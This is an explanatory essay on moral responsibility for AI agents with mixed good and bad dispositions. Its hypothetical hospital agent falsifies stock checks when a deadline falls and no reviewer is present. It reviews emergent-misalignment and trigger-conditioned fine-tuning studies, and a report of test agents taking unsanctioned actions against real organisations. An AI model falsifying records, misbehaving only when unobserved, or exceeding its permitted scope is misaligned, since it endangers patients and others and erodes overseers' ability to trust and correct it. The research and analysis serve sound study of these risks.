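# Moral responsibility for what artificial agents do when their dispositions are partly good and partly bad

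## In what senses can an agent be responsible for an outcome?

A person is morally responsible for an act, or for what follows from it, when praise or blame would be appropriate. Philosophers developed most theories of moral responsibility with adult humans in mind. The same questions now arise about artificial agents, meaning software systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as placing an order, sending a message or changing a record, without a person choosing each one. Such an agent can be helpful and honest in most situations and harmful in a few. When it harms someone, people will want to know who is to blame, and it isn't obvious how the agent's good record affects the answer. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

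### An invented example

In an invented case, with invented figures, a hospital uses an artificial agent to order drugs. The company that trained the agent is its developer, the hospital is its deployer, and the pharmacists who give it tasks are its users. The agent has to check the stock and record the result before it places an order. Of its 1,000 tasks, 100 have a deadline and no reviewer. It falsifies the stock check 20 times in those 100 tasks, recording checks it never made, and once in the other 900. One falsification in ten harms a patient, for example because a drug listed in the record is missing when a patient needs it. The 21 falsifications therefore give 2.1 expected harms, 2 of which come from the 100 tasks with a deadline and no reviewer.

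The same agent catches 30 dosing errors that staff would have missed. One in ten of those would have caused harm, so the agent averts 3 harms. On these figures, patients suffer 0.9 fewer harms per 1,000 tasks with the agent than without it, assuming that staff would have falsified nothing themselves. A manager deciding whether to keep the agent would care about this difference, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for the patient going without a drug.

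### Dispositions and triggers

A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. The usual example is a glass's disposition to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) distinguishes the stimulus condition (the blow) from the manifestation (the shattering). For agents, "trigger" is a handier term for the stimulus condition. In the hospital, the trigger is a deadline when there is no reviewer, and the manifestation is a false entry.

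A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, if the hospital had put a reviewer on every order, the trigger would never have occurred, and the agent could have had the bad disposition for years while keeping an almost clean record. A disposition can also stay hidden when its trigger does occur. A glass wrapped in packing material survives a blow because the packing interrupts the process that leads from the blow to the break. Philosophers call the packing a mask. An order form that required a fresh barcode scan from the shelf for every entry would mask the agent's disposition in a similar way.

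Masks are a problem for the simplest definition of a disposition, on which a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. The packed glass would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. A thing can also meet the definition without having the disposition. For example, a dead electrical wire could be attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live at that instant. The wire would conduct on contact, but it has no disposition to conduct while it is dead. Some philosophers defend the simple definition by saying that the packed glass has lost its disposition to break when struck and keeps only a narrower one, to break when struck without the packing. This dispute matters less for judging an agent than it might, since both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck once the packing comes off.

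David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, hold that a thing has a disposition when it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the cases where the condition holds. Context helps to fix what proportion is suitable. On this view, the hospital agent can have a disposition to falsify even though it stays honest in 80 of the 100 tasks where the trigger is present. It falsifies one in five of those tasks and one in 900 of the others, so the rate is 180 times as high when the trigger is present. Where patients depend on the record, one in five is easily enough to count as a disposition. One in 900 looks more like a stray error, though nobody could say exactly what rate separates the two. A known weakness of the proposal is that it is very hard to say how to count or weigh all the possible cases, and the 100 tasks that actually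 happened are only a sample of them.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) write in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that to ask whether an AI system is compassionate is to ask about a standing disposition, a set of truths about what it would do across many different circumstances. The same goes for honesty. The hospital agent made 979 honest entries, but 899 of them came from conditions under which it hardly ever falsifies anything, so they are weak evidence about what it does when it has a deadline and nobody is looking.

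### Four ways of being mixed

An agent has mixed dispositions when it has some dispositions to act well and others to act badly. People can have mixed dispositions in at least four ways.

- A good and a bad motive can be active at once. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, describes a person who consciously holds egalitarian views and still finds herself taking someone's race as a reason not to trust or hire her. Both attitudes bear on the same decision and pull in opposite directions.
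- A bad disposition can have a trigger. A driver who is courteous all week starts cutting people off the moment she is late. On the days when she is on time she isn't holding anything back.
- Conduct can be good in one domain and bad in another. An accountant keeps his clients' books to the penny and lies to his wife about money, and he does both on the same afternoon.
- A good disposition can simply be missing somewhere. A nurse who double-checks every adult dose never formed the habit with children's doses. He has no tendency to harm children. A mistake gets through because he does nothing to stop it.

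These aren sharply distinct (a domain is, in a way, a very wide trigger), and an observer often can't tell from behaviour alone which one an agent has. The hospital agent, as described, has a bad disposition with a trigger. But the same rates of 20 in 100 and 1 in 900 could come from an agent whose motive to finish on time is present in every task but usually outweighed by a motive to report truthfully. They could also come from an agent that learned to make honest checks only where someone would look, and that falsifies only because it takes less work.

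### Six senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility is the least demanding sense, since it requires only that the agent caused the outcome. A toddler who pulls on a tablecloth and breaks the plates is causally responsible for the damage, but no sensible person blames her. In this sense, even a planet in a lifeless universe is responsible for the shadow on its moon, an example from Anjum, Lie and Mumford's *Dispositions and Ethics*. Competent adults can also cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. The hospital agent is causally responsible for its false entries, whether or not it is morally responsible for them.

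Three further senses come from a debate among moral philosophers. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker argued for answerability as a third sense in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011).

An agent is responsible for an act in the sense of attributability when the act shows something morally good or bad about the agent. A guest who sneers at a waiter shows contempt, and the others at the table think less of him even if nobody speaks up. An agent is answerable for an act when others can ask the agent for its reasons. If a close friend skips your wedding, you can ask her why, meaning what she thought justified it. Smith contrasts this with "Why are you so short?", which could at most request an explanation, since nobody has a justification for their height. An agent is accountable for an act when others may hold the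 agent to demands and sanction it for breaking them. A flatmate who spends the rent money owes it back, and the rest of the household may resent him and stop trusting him with the account. Watson thought accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes a person to adverse treatment. Someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for a standard may have a complaint against being held to it, even if what he did reflects badly on him.

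Shoemaker later developed the distinction into a full theory in his book *Responsibility from the Margins*, which Talbert (2016) reviews. Each sense of responsibility concerns a different aspect of what philosophers call quality of will, which is how much an agent's actions show that it cares about what matters morally. Attributability concerns the agent's character, answerability its judgment, and accountability its regard for other people. An agent can be responsible in one sense but not another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath can merit disdain for his cruelty, but anger that demands he grasp what he has done is out of place, because he lacks the empathy to meet the demand. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be accountable for hurting someone without being answerable for poor moral judgment. Talbert is not convinced about the psychopath. People stay angry at the dead, who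 will never acknowledge anything, and he suspects that some blaming anger is a response to cruelty itself, even when there is no hope of a reply.

Smith rejects this division. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is answerability where the agent has violated an obligation to someone. She doesn't count what Shoemaker calls attributability as responsibility. They disagree, for instance, about a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects who she is but rests on no reasons she could give, so she isn't answerable for it. Smith replies that the care responds to their history together, and that a mother who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the matter rationally. If Shoemaker is right, a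 false entry by the hospital agent might reflect badly on it even though asking for its reasons made no sense, but if Smith is right, that verdict would not be about responsibility. It is safer to keep the terms separate, because if Smith is right, the separate questions will turn out to be the same question.

Basic desert means deserving blame or punishment simply for having done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Suppose a colleague took the credit for your work and retires tomorrow, so reproaching him will not reform him or warn anyone else. If he deserves the reproach anyway, that is basic desert. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought there was no such thing. For him, asking who is responsible meant asking whose punishment or reward would change conduct. Derk Pereboom also rejects blame based on desert, but accepts blame that protects potential victims, mends relationships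 or improves character. Rudy-Hiller's *It's (almost) all about desert* argues that the most basic disagreement among theories of responsibility is about the role of deserved harm. The hospital can have good reason to switch its agent off or retrain it without anyone supposing that the agent deserves to suffer.

Legal liability, finally, means being subject to a penalty or a duty to pay under the law. A bakery may have to pay for a crash that its delivery driver caused, even if the owner chose him carefully and nobody thinks worse of her. A court could likewise decide who compensates the injured patient without answering any of the moral questions about the falsified stock check.

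### The act and its outcome

Falsifying a record is the agent's act, but whether a patient then comes to harm depends on which drug is missing, on what night, and on whether a nurse notices in time. Philosophers usually derive responsibility for the outcome from responsibility for the act. Carolina Sartorio's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, has three parts: the agent is responsible for the act, the act causes the outcome, and the agent knew or should have known what was likely to follow. For example, someone who drops a lit cigarette in dry grass may well be responsible for the resulting fire, even though he didn't intend it.

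Anjum and colleagues add that an agent's degree of responsibility seems to depend on how strong the tendency towards the outcome was. If a man eating an apple in the street leads to a bank robbery through a freak chain of coincidences, he has almost no responsibility for the robbery. A man who sets off a bomb in a crowded square has a great deal, even though a bird might have pecked the fuse loose and prevented the explosion. A one-in-ten chance of harming a patient is too high to count as a freak coincidence. Whether the agent or anyone else was in a position to know about that chance is a separate question.

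Omissions complicate this. A bystander who leaves a float on the bank while a man drowns may be responsible for the death, although many philosophers deny that he caused it. He is connected to the death because throwing the float would have saved the man. When an agent lacks a good disposition, as with the nurse and the children's doses, harm typically comes about through an omission like this, and someone looking for a bad act that caused it may not find one.

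Luck also affects outcomes, and philosophers disagree about whether it affects blame. Suppose two assassins have the same aim and the same motives, but one kills his target and the other's bullet hits a passing bird. Some philosophers hold the killer more blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that the killer is responsible for more things but not to a greater degree, and Andrew Khoury denies that outcomes can make anyone blameworthy at all. The same question arises for the hospital agent. About 2 of its 21 falsifications harm someone, though the agent acts no differently in those cases than in the others. If the chances are independent, a second hospital with an identical agent and the same record of falsification would have an 11 percent chance of seeing no injuries.

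Zimmerman extends the thought to a person who would have been willing to kill but never tried, only because the circumstances never favoured it. If blame depends only on willingness, this person is as blameworthy as the two who fired. By the same reasoning, an agent whose bad disposition is never triggered would be as much to blame as one that has falsified 20 stock checks, if either can be to blame at all. Critics answer that many people whom everyone considers blameless would do terrible things in the wrong circumstances. This objection is strong, and it suggests that having a bad disposition is different from being to blame for something, even if the disposition explains why the bad act occurred.

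### Three questions

Suppose a patient has gone without a drug because of a false entry. Is the agent itself responsible in more than a causal sense, and does its good conduct elsewhere change the answer?

People may also be responsible for the harm a machine does, but it can be hard to say which people. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated, found it hard to blame any single person. When an agent picks its own steps, there is the further worry of a responsibility gap, a harm for which neither a human being nor the machine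 seems to be responsible.

The late driver, the accountant and the nurse each have one body and one continuous life, and they can feel hurt by a reproach. Some of people's verdicts about them may depend on these facts, which could limit what the comparisons show about artificial agents.

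## How can one artificial agent have both good and bad dispositions?

Most of today's artificial agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent's honesty and dishonesty both come from the model's training, not from rules someone wrote into it. Training happens in stages, and a later stage usually doesn't erase everything the model learned earlier.

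### From many characters to one

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next words in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Much of this text is by or about people, so predicting it well depends on what sort of person is speaking or acting. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story about Linda, who asks an ex-colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what he wants and how he treats a friend who is in his way. By the end of pretraining, a model can write as a loyal friend, a con man, a careful nurse or a sloppy one. A recognisable pattern of such traits is a character, which many researchers call a persona.

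In the second stage, post-training, the developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the model until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. According to the persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues at the developer Anthropic published in February 2026, this stage mostly refines one of the many characters that the model can already produce. Someone who uses an AI assistant then mostly interacts with that character. The model can still produce the other characters, and further training or an unusual context can bring one of them out. If the theory is right, it is not very surprising that one agent can have both good and bad dispositions.

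The theory also predicts that further training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. A programmer who slips a security hole into a client's code unasked is probably malicious, or at least unprofessional, while one who writes the same hole because a teacher wanted an example is doing what was asked. Marks and colleagues liken this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

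### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the theory predates its name. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset consisted of coding tasks with insecure solutions that the user hadn't requested and the assistant didn't flag. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational purpose produced them.

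Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the training on four models. They sampled 30 answers to each of Betley's eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment with human values.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
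| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two GPT rows give clearer evidence than the Qwen rows. Training on secure code also lowered the Qwen scores, and the Qwen models' answers became much less coherent after either kind of training, so some of the drop in their scores may be ordinary damage from fine-tuning.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues report an internal pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger with emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they amplified the pattern and better when they suppressed it. Marks and colleagues stress that the same pattern is active when a model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which suggests that fine-tuning steered the model towards something it had learned in pretraining. Wang's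 team also read the written reasoning of models that they had rewarded for incorrect advice. Some of this reasoning mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

Very little training can change an agent's dispositions. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on psychological questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour well beyond those items.

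If fine-tuning works by shifting a model's character, data that display a bad character should cause more misalignment than data that are merely wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They generated answers to users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance under an instruction to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and used an existing set of incorrect advice for comparison. Models trained on the evil answers became clearly misaligned but did about as well as before on a general knowledge test. Models trained on the incorrect advice did worse on that test but showed almost no misalignment. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can change a latent variable, an internal factor that isn't directly visible but affects behaviour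 across many tasks.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The evil answers already displayed the trait that the researchers then measured, so the model had to generalize less than one that went from insecure code to praising Nazis. The researchers also scored strictly, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or plainly unethical, so a dangerously wrong answer about medication could score zero.

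### Good behaviour with a trigger

The hospital agent falsifies stock checks mainly when it has a deadline and no reviewer, so a model that misbehaves everywhere isn't much like it. Dubiński and colleagues produced a closer match by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 percent were harmless and 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to Betley's standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, the rate of misaligned answers was zero for a user bored on a road trip but 8.7 percent for a user bored on a fishing trip. Adding "in the maritime industry" to a question about making a quick buck raised the rate from zero to 4.3 percent, even though no training example had dealt with boredom or money.

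The researchers got higher rates of misaligned answers by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Without a cue, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mix. The researchers then asked for answers as a string in the programming language Python, a harmless request that resembles the coding tasks. With only 20 percent insecure code in the mix, this instruction raised the rates to 22.3 percent for GPT-4o and 31.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

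Training the bad behaviour away has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but coding cues still brought out misaligned answers. Even the educational version of the insecure code, which had looked harmless in 2025, left GPT-4.1 misaligned when a prompt contained cues from that training. These repairs lowered the rate of bad answers when the cue was present. The experiments are also small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. But real training data nearly always mix good and bad examples, and a few bad examples mixed with many good ones produced a trigger here.

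Su and colleagues deliberately trained a model to respond to a trigger. They paired 500 prompts that began with a trigger word or phrase with malicious answers, and the same prompts without the trigger with benign answers. The bad trait then appeared strongly when the trigger was present and stayed near its original level otherwise. They call what the model has learned its "character" and what shows in its behaviour its "persona", which is roughly the distinction between a disposition and its manifestation.

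In the fish and Python cases, the standard tests didn't include the trigger. This is a problem for a developer or a hospital, because the people choosing the tests may not know that fishing or Python is relevant.

### How consistent is the bad character?

Asking a model might be one way to find out whether it has a bad disposition. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves without seeing examples of their own behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the wrong trivia answers and fell to 0.43 after the correct ones. With code,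 it rose from the same 0.07 to 0.39 and fell to 0.24.

The self-ratings changed in the same direction as the behaviour, but for the trivia models they improved more than the behaviour did. These models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 after the wrong trivia and 0.14 after the correction. Most of the difference came from the two smaller models, since the largest model's actual harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the harmfulness figure uses the worst of ten answers to each question while the self-rating is an average. Even so, a smaller model could describe itself as nearly harmless and still give harmful answers.

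Anietta Weckauff, who worked on that study, later found a sharper mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave. For *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), she and her colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets of bad advice or insecure code. They showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice picked the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the well-behaved description every time. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the questions respectively.

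The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99 percent of the time when that answer was harmful. The insecure-code model did so 14 percent of the time for harmful answers and 97 percent for harmless ones. If fine-tuning had selected a single villain who behaves badly and knows it, the insecure-code model should also have picked its own harmful answers. Even self-descriptions that match the behaviour may not report anything internal, since a malicious character in a story would also call itself malicious.

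Each of the six models gave a harmful answer to a larger share of the questions over ten attempts than over one. Given the same question, the same model sometimes answered harmfully and sometimes didn't. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad disposition.

### How much do characters explain?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the Assistant accounts for all goal-directed behaviour and the rest of the model is like an engine running a simulation. At the other, the underlying model has aims of its own and merely plays the Assistant. In between, training may produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, for example, the model might learn to produce a character who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch, for that topic only,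 to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The user gets the same false denial either way, but in the second case no character has lied. The hospital agent's false entries could have arisen similarly, and it is a further question whether either character would be the agent's own.

Some observations don't fit the simplest version of the theory. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin toss decided between an easy probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water, and had it continue the user's side of the dialogue. It wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training showed no such preference. The Assistant's preferences seem to have spread into text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be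 writing. The whole model could have taken on the preferences, or one character's traits may just be affecting how the model writes others.

Costa and Vicente offer a rival explanation of emergent misalignment, persona-model collapse, in which harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had each model answer 30 questions about morality in 100 different roles, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated every question ten times. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19 percent of its answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so in 73 percent. Its answers also varied more when the same role was asked the same question again. The fine-tuned GPT-4o could still follow the rating instructions in a simple lookup task, so the change wasn't just a failure to follow the format.

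Costa and Vicente's best evidence against a simple switch of character is that most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly when answering without a role. When the original models played a toxic character, their ratings for both dropped. But much of the instability isn't specific to harmful training. Repeatability fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code, and GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose to 48 percent after secure code. Costa and Vicente don't claim that collapse replaces selection, since both could happen in the same model. A mixed agent has a good character and a bad one if selection is the main cause, but if collapse is, it has a single character that has become blurred, and it may be a mistake to look for a bad one.

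A second rival explanation doesn't involve characters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close prompts were to the harmful training data in a model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and harmfulness (-1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Distance did not have this effect when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to be evil. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil character.

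This counts more against a model that turns evil everywhere at once than against a character that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results. Such a character would help to explain why fishing trips were worse than road trips. If this interpretation is right, a trigger has no sharp boundary, and the risk rises as a situation becomes more like the bad examples. But in three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. Those prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, so open-endedness may explain some of the effect attributed to distance. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this problem.

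### A mix measured in a realistic test

All of these researchers made their models bad on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across a mix of good and bad dispositions that it hadn't set out to create. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The report places the case alongside recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. In OpenAI's incident, its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

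Most of the runs went as intended. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 bad actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

The one-in-five figure isn't a reliable measure of the strength of a disposition in Mythos 5. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and some later runs used what an earlier run had left behind, so the nine runs aren't independent. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, which is not how the public gets these models.

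The trigger is uncertain too. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but some agents did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also couldn't establish when an agent was treating the situation as fictional. An agent that attacks only what it takes to be a fictional target has a different disposition from one that attacks real people, even if the two behave identically in the test.

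### More than a frequency?

The fine-tuning experiments give some reason to think that a disposition is more than a conditional frequency, such as 22.3 percent of answers when the prompt asks for a Python string. A frequency count covers only the cases already run, but Li and colleagues could predict which prompts would draw harmful answers from measurements they took before the harmful training. Wang's team could raise or lower the rate by changing one internal pattern, much as a glassmaker can make glass less fragile by changing its structure. In both cases, something about the model's internal state helps to explain the frequency.

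Different internal states may produce similar misaligned answers, so a repair that works on one could fail on another. Li and colleagues compared the internal direction that marks misalignment in models with different training histories. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but the one from a model trained on insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. When they used the insecure-code direction to try to suppress misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

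For Mythos 5, AISI's report gives only the count and some possible triggers. The count justifies tighter controls, which AISI has announced, but it doesn't show whether the nine runs came from a stable tendency that would appear in other difficult tasks or from the peculiarities of one challenge over four days in July. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

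## What would an artificial agent need in order to be morally responsible?

The hospital agent caused its false entries, but it would have to meet further conditions to be morally responsible for them. Philosophers disagree about which ones. Some proposed conditions concern the agent's abilities, such as telling right from wrong and acting on the difference, and others concern its nature, such as whether it can feel anything.

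### Choice, judgment and control

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between doing something good and something bad, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. They wrote the book partly to work out whether an organised group can be responsible for what it does, so these conditions don't assume a human body or brain. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai 2024) applies them to language models.

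The hospital agent meets the first condition, since a patient may go without a drug if the agent records a check it never made. List and Pettit ask only what is at stake in the choice, so the condition is met even if the choice is significant only for the people around the agent.

Judging the options takes evidence as well as understanding. The agent has evidence that it skipped the stock check, because the check is missing from its log. But it may have no evidence that one in ten false entries harms a patient. If its instructions treat the check as a formality, a pharmacist with the same instructions and evidence would have a partial excuse.

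Dai mainly doubts that a model has the control responsibility requires, because it can write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. It does control its own text, but she thinks this makes it a candidate for blame only for single passages, not for harms that build up across many. Her first point applies better to a chatbot than to an agent that orders drugs, because the agent makes a false entry by writing it. Her second point still holds for the agent, since it writes one entry at a time and nothing suggests that it controls how often it falsifies entries overall.

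Control can also fail in a single task. If the stock database is down, the agent can't make the check, but it can still record that it didn't.

### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give a more exact account of control, which they call guidance control, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The agent must own the mechanism that produces the act, and the mechanism must respond to reasons. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that the agent need not have been able to do otherwise. A mechanism is the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation, habit or panic. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, change the reasons, and ask what the agent would do.

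A strongly responsive mechanism would lead the agent to act differently whenever there was sufficient reason to. Requiring this for responsibility is too strict, because people who do wrong usually had sufficient reason not to, and hardly any of them would qualify for blame. A weakly responsive mechanism needs only one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. This requirement is too lenient, because it could be met by an agent that falsified records whatever the danger to patients but stopped if the drug's name began with Q.

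Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness, which separates recognising reasons (receptivity) from acting on them (reactivity). *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) describes their standard as regular receptivity with weak reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. But it only has to act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible case.

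Alfred Mele objects that weak reactivity isn't enough. His example is a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that only a fire would get him out of the house. The man would react to one reason, so he is weakly reactive, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing his sister's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza defend their view by claiming that anyone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this, arguing that receptivity in psychopaths splits into at least two sub-systems, which suggests that reactivity does too. If that is right, an agent that stops falsifying when it expects an audit has shown that it can react to the risk of being caught, but not that it can react to a patient's need.

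### Habits and intelligent capacities

An agent can also do what the reasons favour without recognising them. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, take up Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits and intelligent capacities, which he also called skills. A habit, like tying shoelaces, takes practice to acquire and then runs much the same way each time. A skill, like driving or moral reasoning, involves watching for what could go wrong and adjusting to it. Both are acquired, unlike the fragility of a glass. A nurse who double-checks adult doses out of habit may never think to do the same for a child, whereas a nurse with the skill would see that the same reason applies.

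Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that skill gives an agent a basic kind of responsibility. Skilled agents come to treat features of a situation as reasons. They can learn from criticism and explain what they did, which makes them answerable for it.

Older AI programs that follow fixed rules have neither habits nor skills in this sense. A rule-based chess program that keeps losing to the same strategy will go on losing to it. Reinforcement learning systems, by contrast, acquire their abilities by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. Yet Kasirzadeh and McGeer conclude that these abilities don't fit either human category neatly, and call them "blended". A trained system doesn't get worse without practice, as a pianist does, and it doesn't get tired or distracted. But a simpler system can fail when conditions differ only mildly from its training, often where a person would have had no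 trouble, which makes its failures hard to predict. More advanced systems carry abilities over from one task to another, though often only after further training.

Unlike Ryle's skilled agent, who is still learning, an agent built on a language model learns only for the length of a task unless someone retrains it or gives it a memory. Dai points out that running a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a pharmacist objects to an entry, the hospital agent may correct itself for the rest of that task, but without retraining or a memory it will start the next one without the correction.

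Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether learning systems can respond to reasons, and they think it is probably a matter of degree. To be morally responsible, a system would also have to respond to moral reasons.

### Moral understanding

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma divides the knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. The agent must be able to use concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic moral principles, identify the facts that make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

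The hospital agent could probably pass a written test of all four. Asked whether it is wrong to record a check that nobody made, it would say yes and explain the risk to patients. But whatever produces that answer may have no influence on what the agent records. The models that Weckauff and her colleagues trained on insecure code described themselves as well behaved and still gave harmful answers. A better test of understanding would be whether the principle affects what the agent does when it has a deadline and no reviewer.

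Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that these abilities presuppose consciousness, and that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. His second point is mainly about accountability, because reproaching an agent might be pointless even if it understood that its act was wrong.

### Sentience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral understanding depends on sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a moral zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as people do but feels nothing. It feels no satisfaction when it gives to charity and no guilt when it betrays its friends. She argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in some of their functions.

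Véliz argues that a morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons, and that a reason is something that matters to the agent. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel. Such a being also can't understand what it is to hurt someone, since that takes some experience of pain. A robot might offer to carry a person's heavy shopping, but for the robot the person's aching arms are only part of an instruction, not a reason to help. Véliz also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but, she argues, can't appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions.

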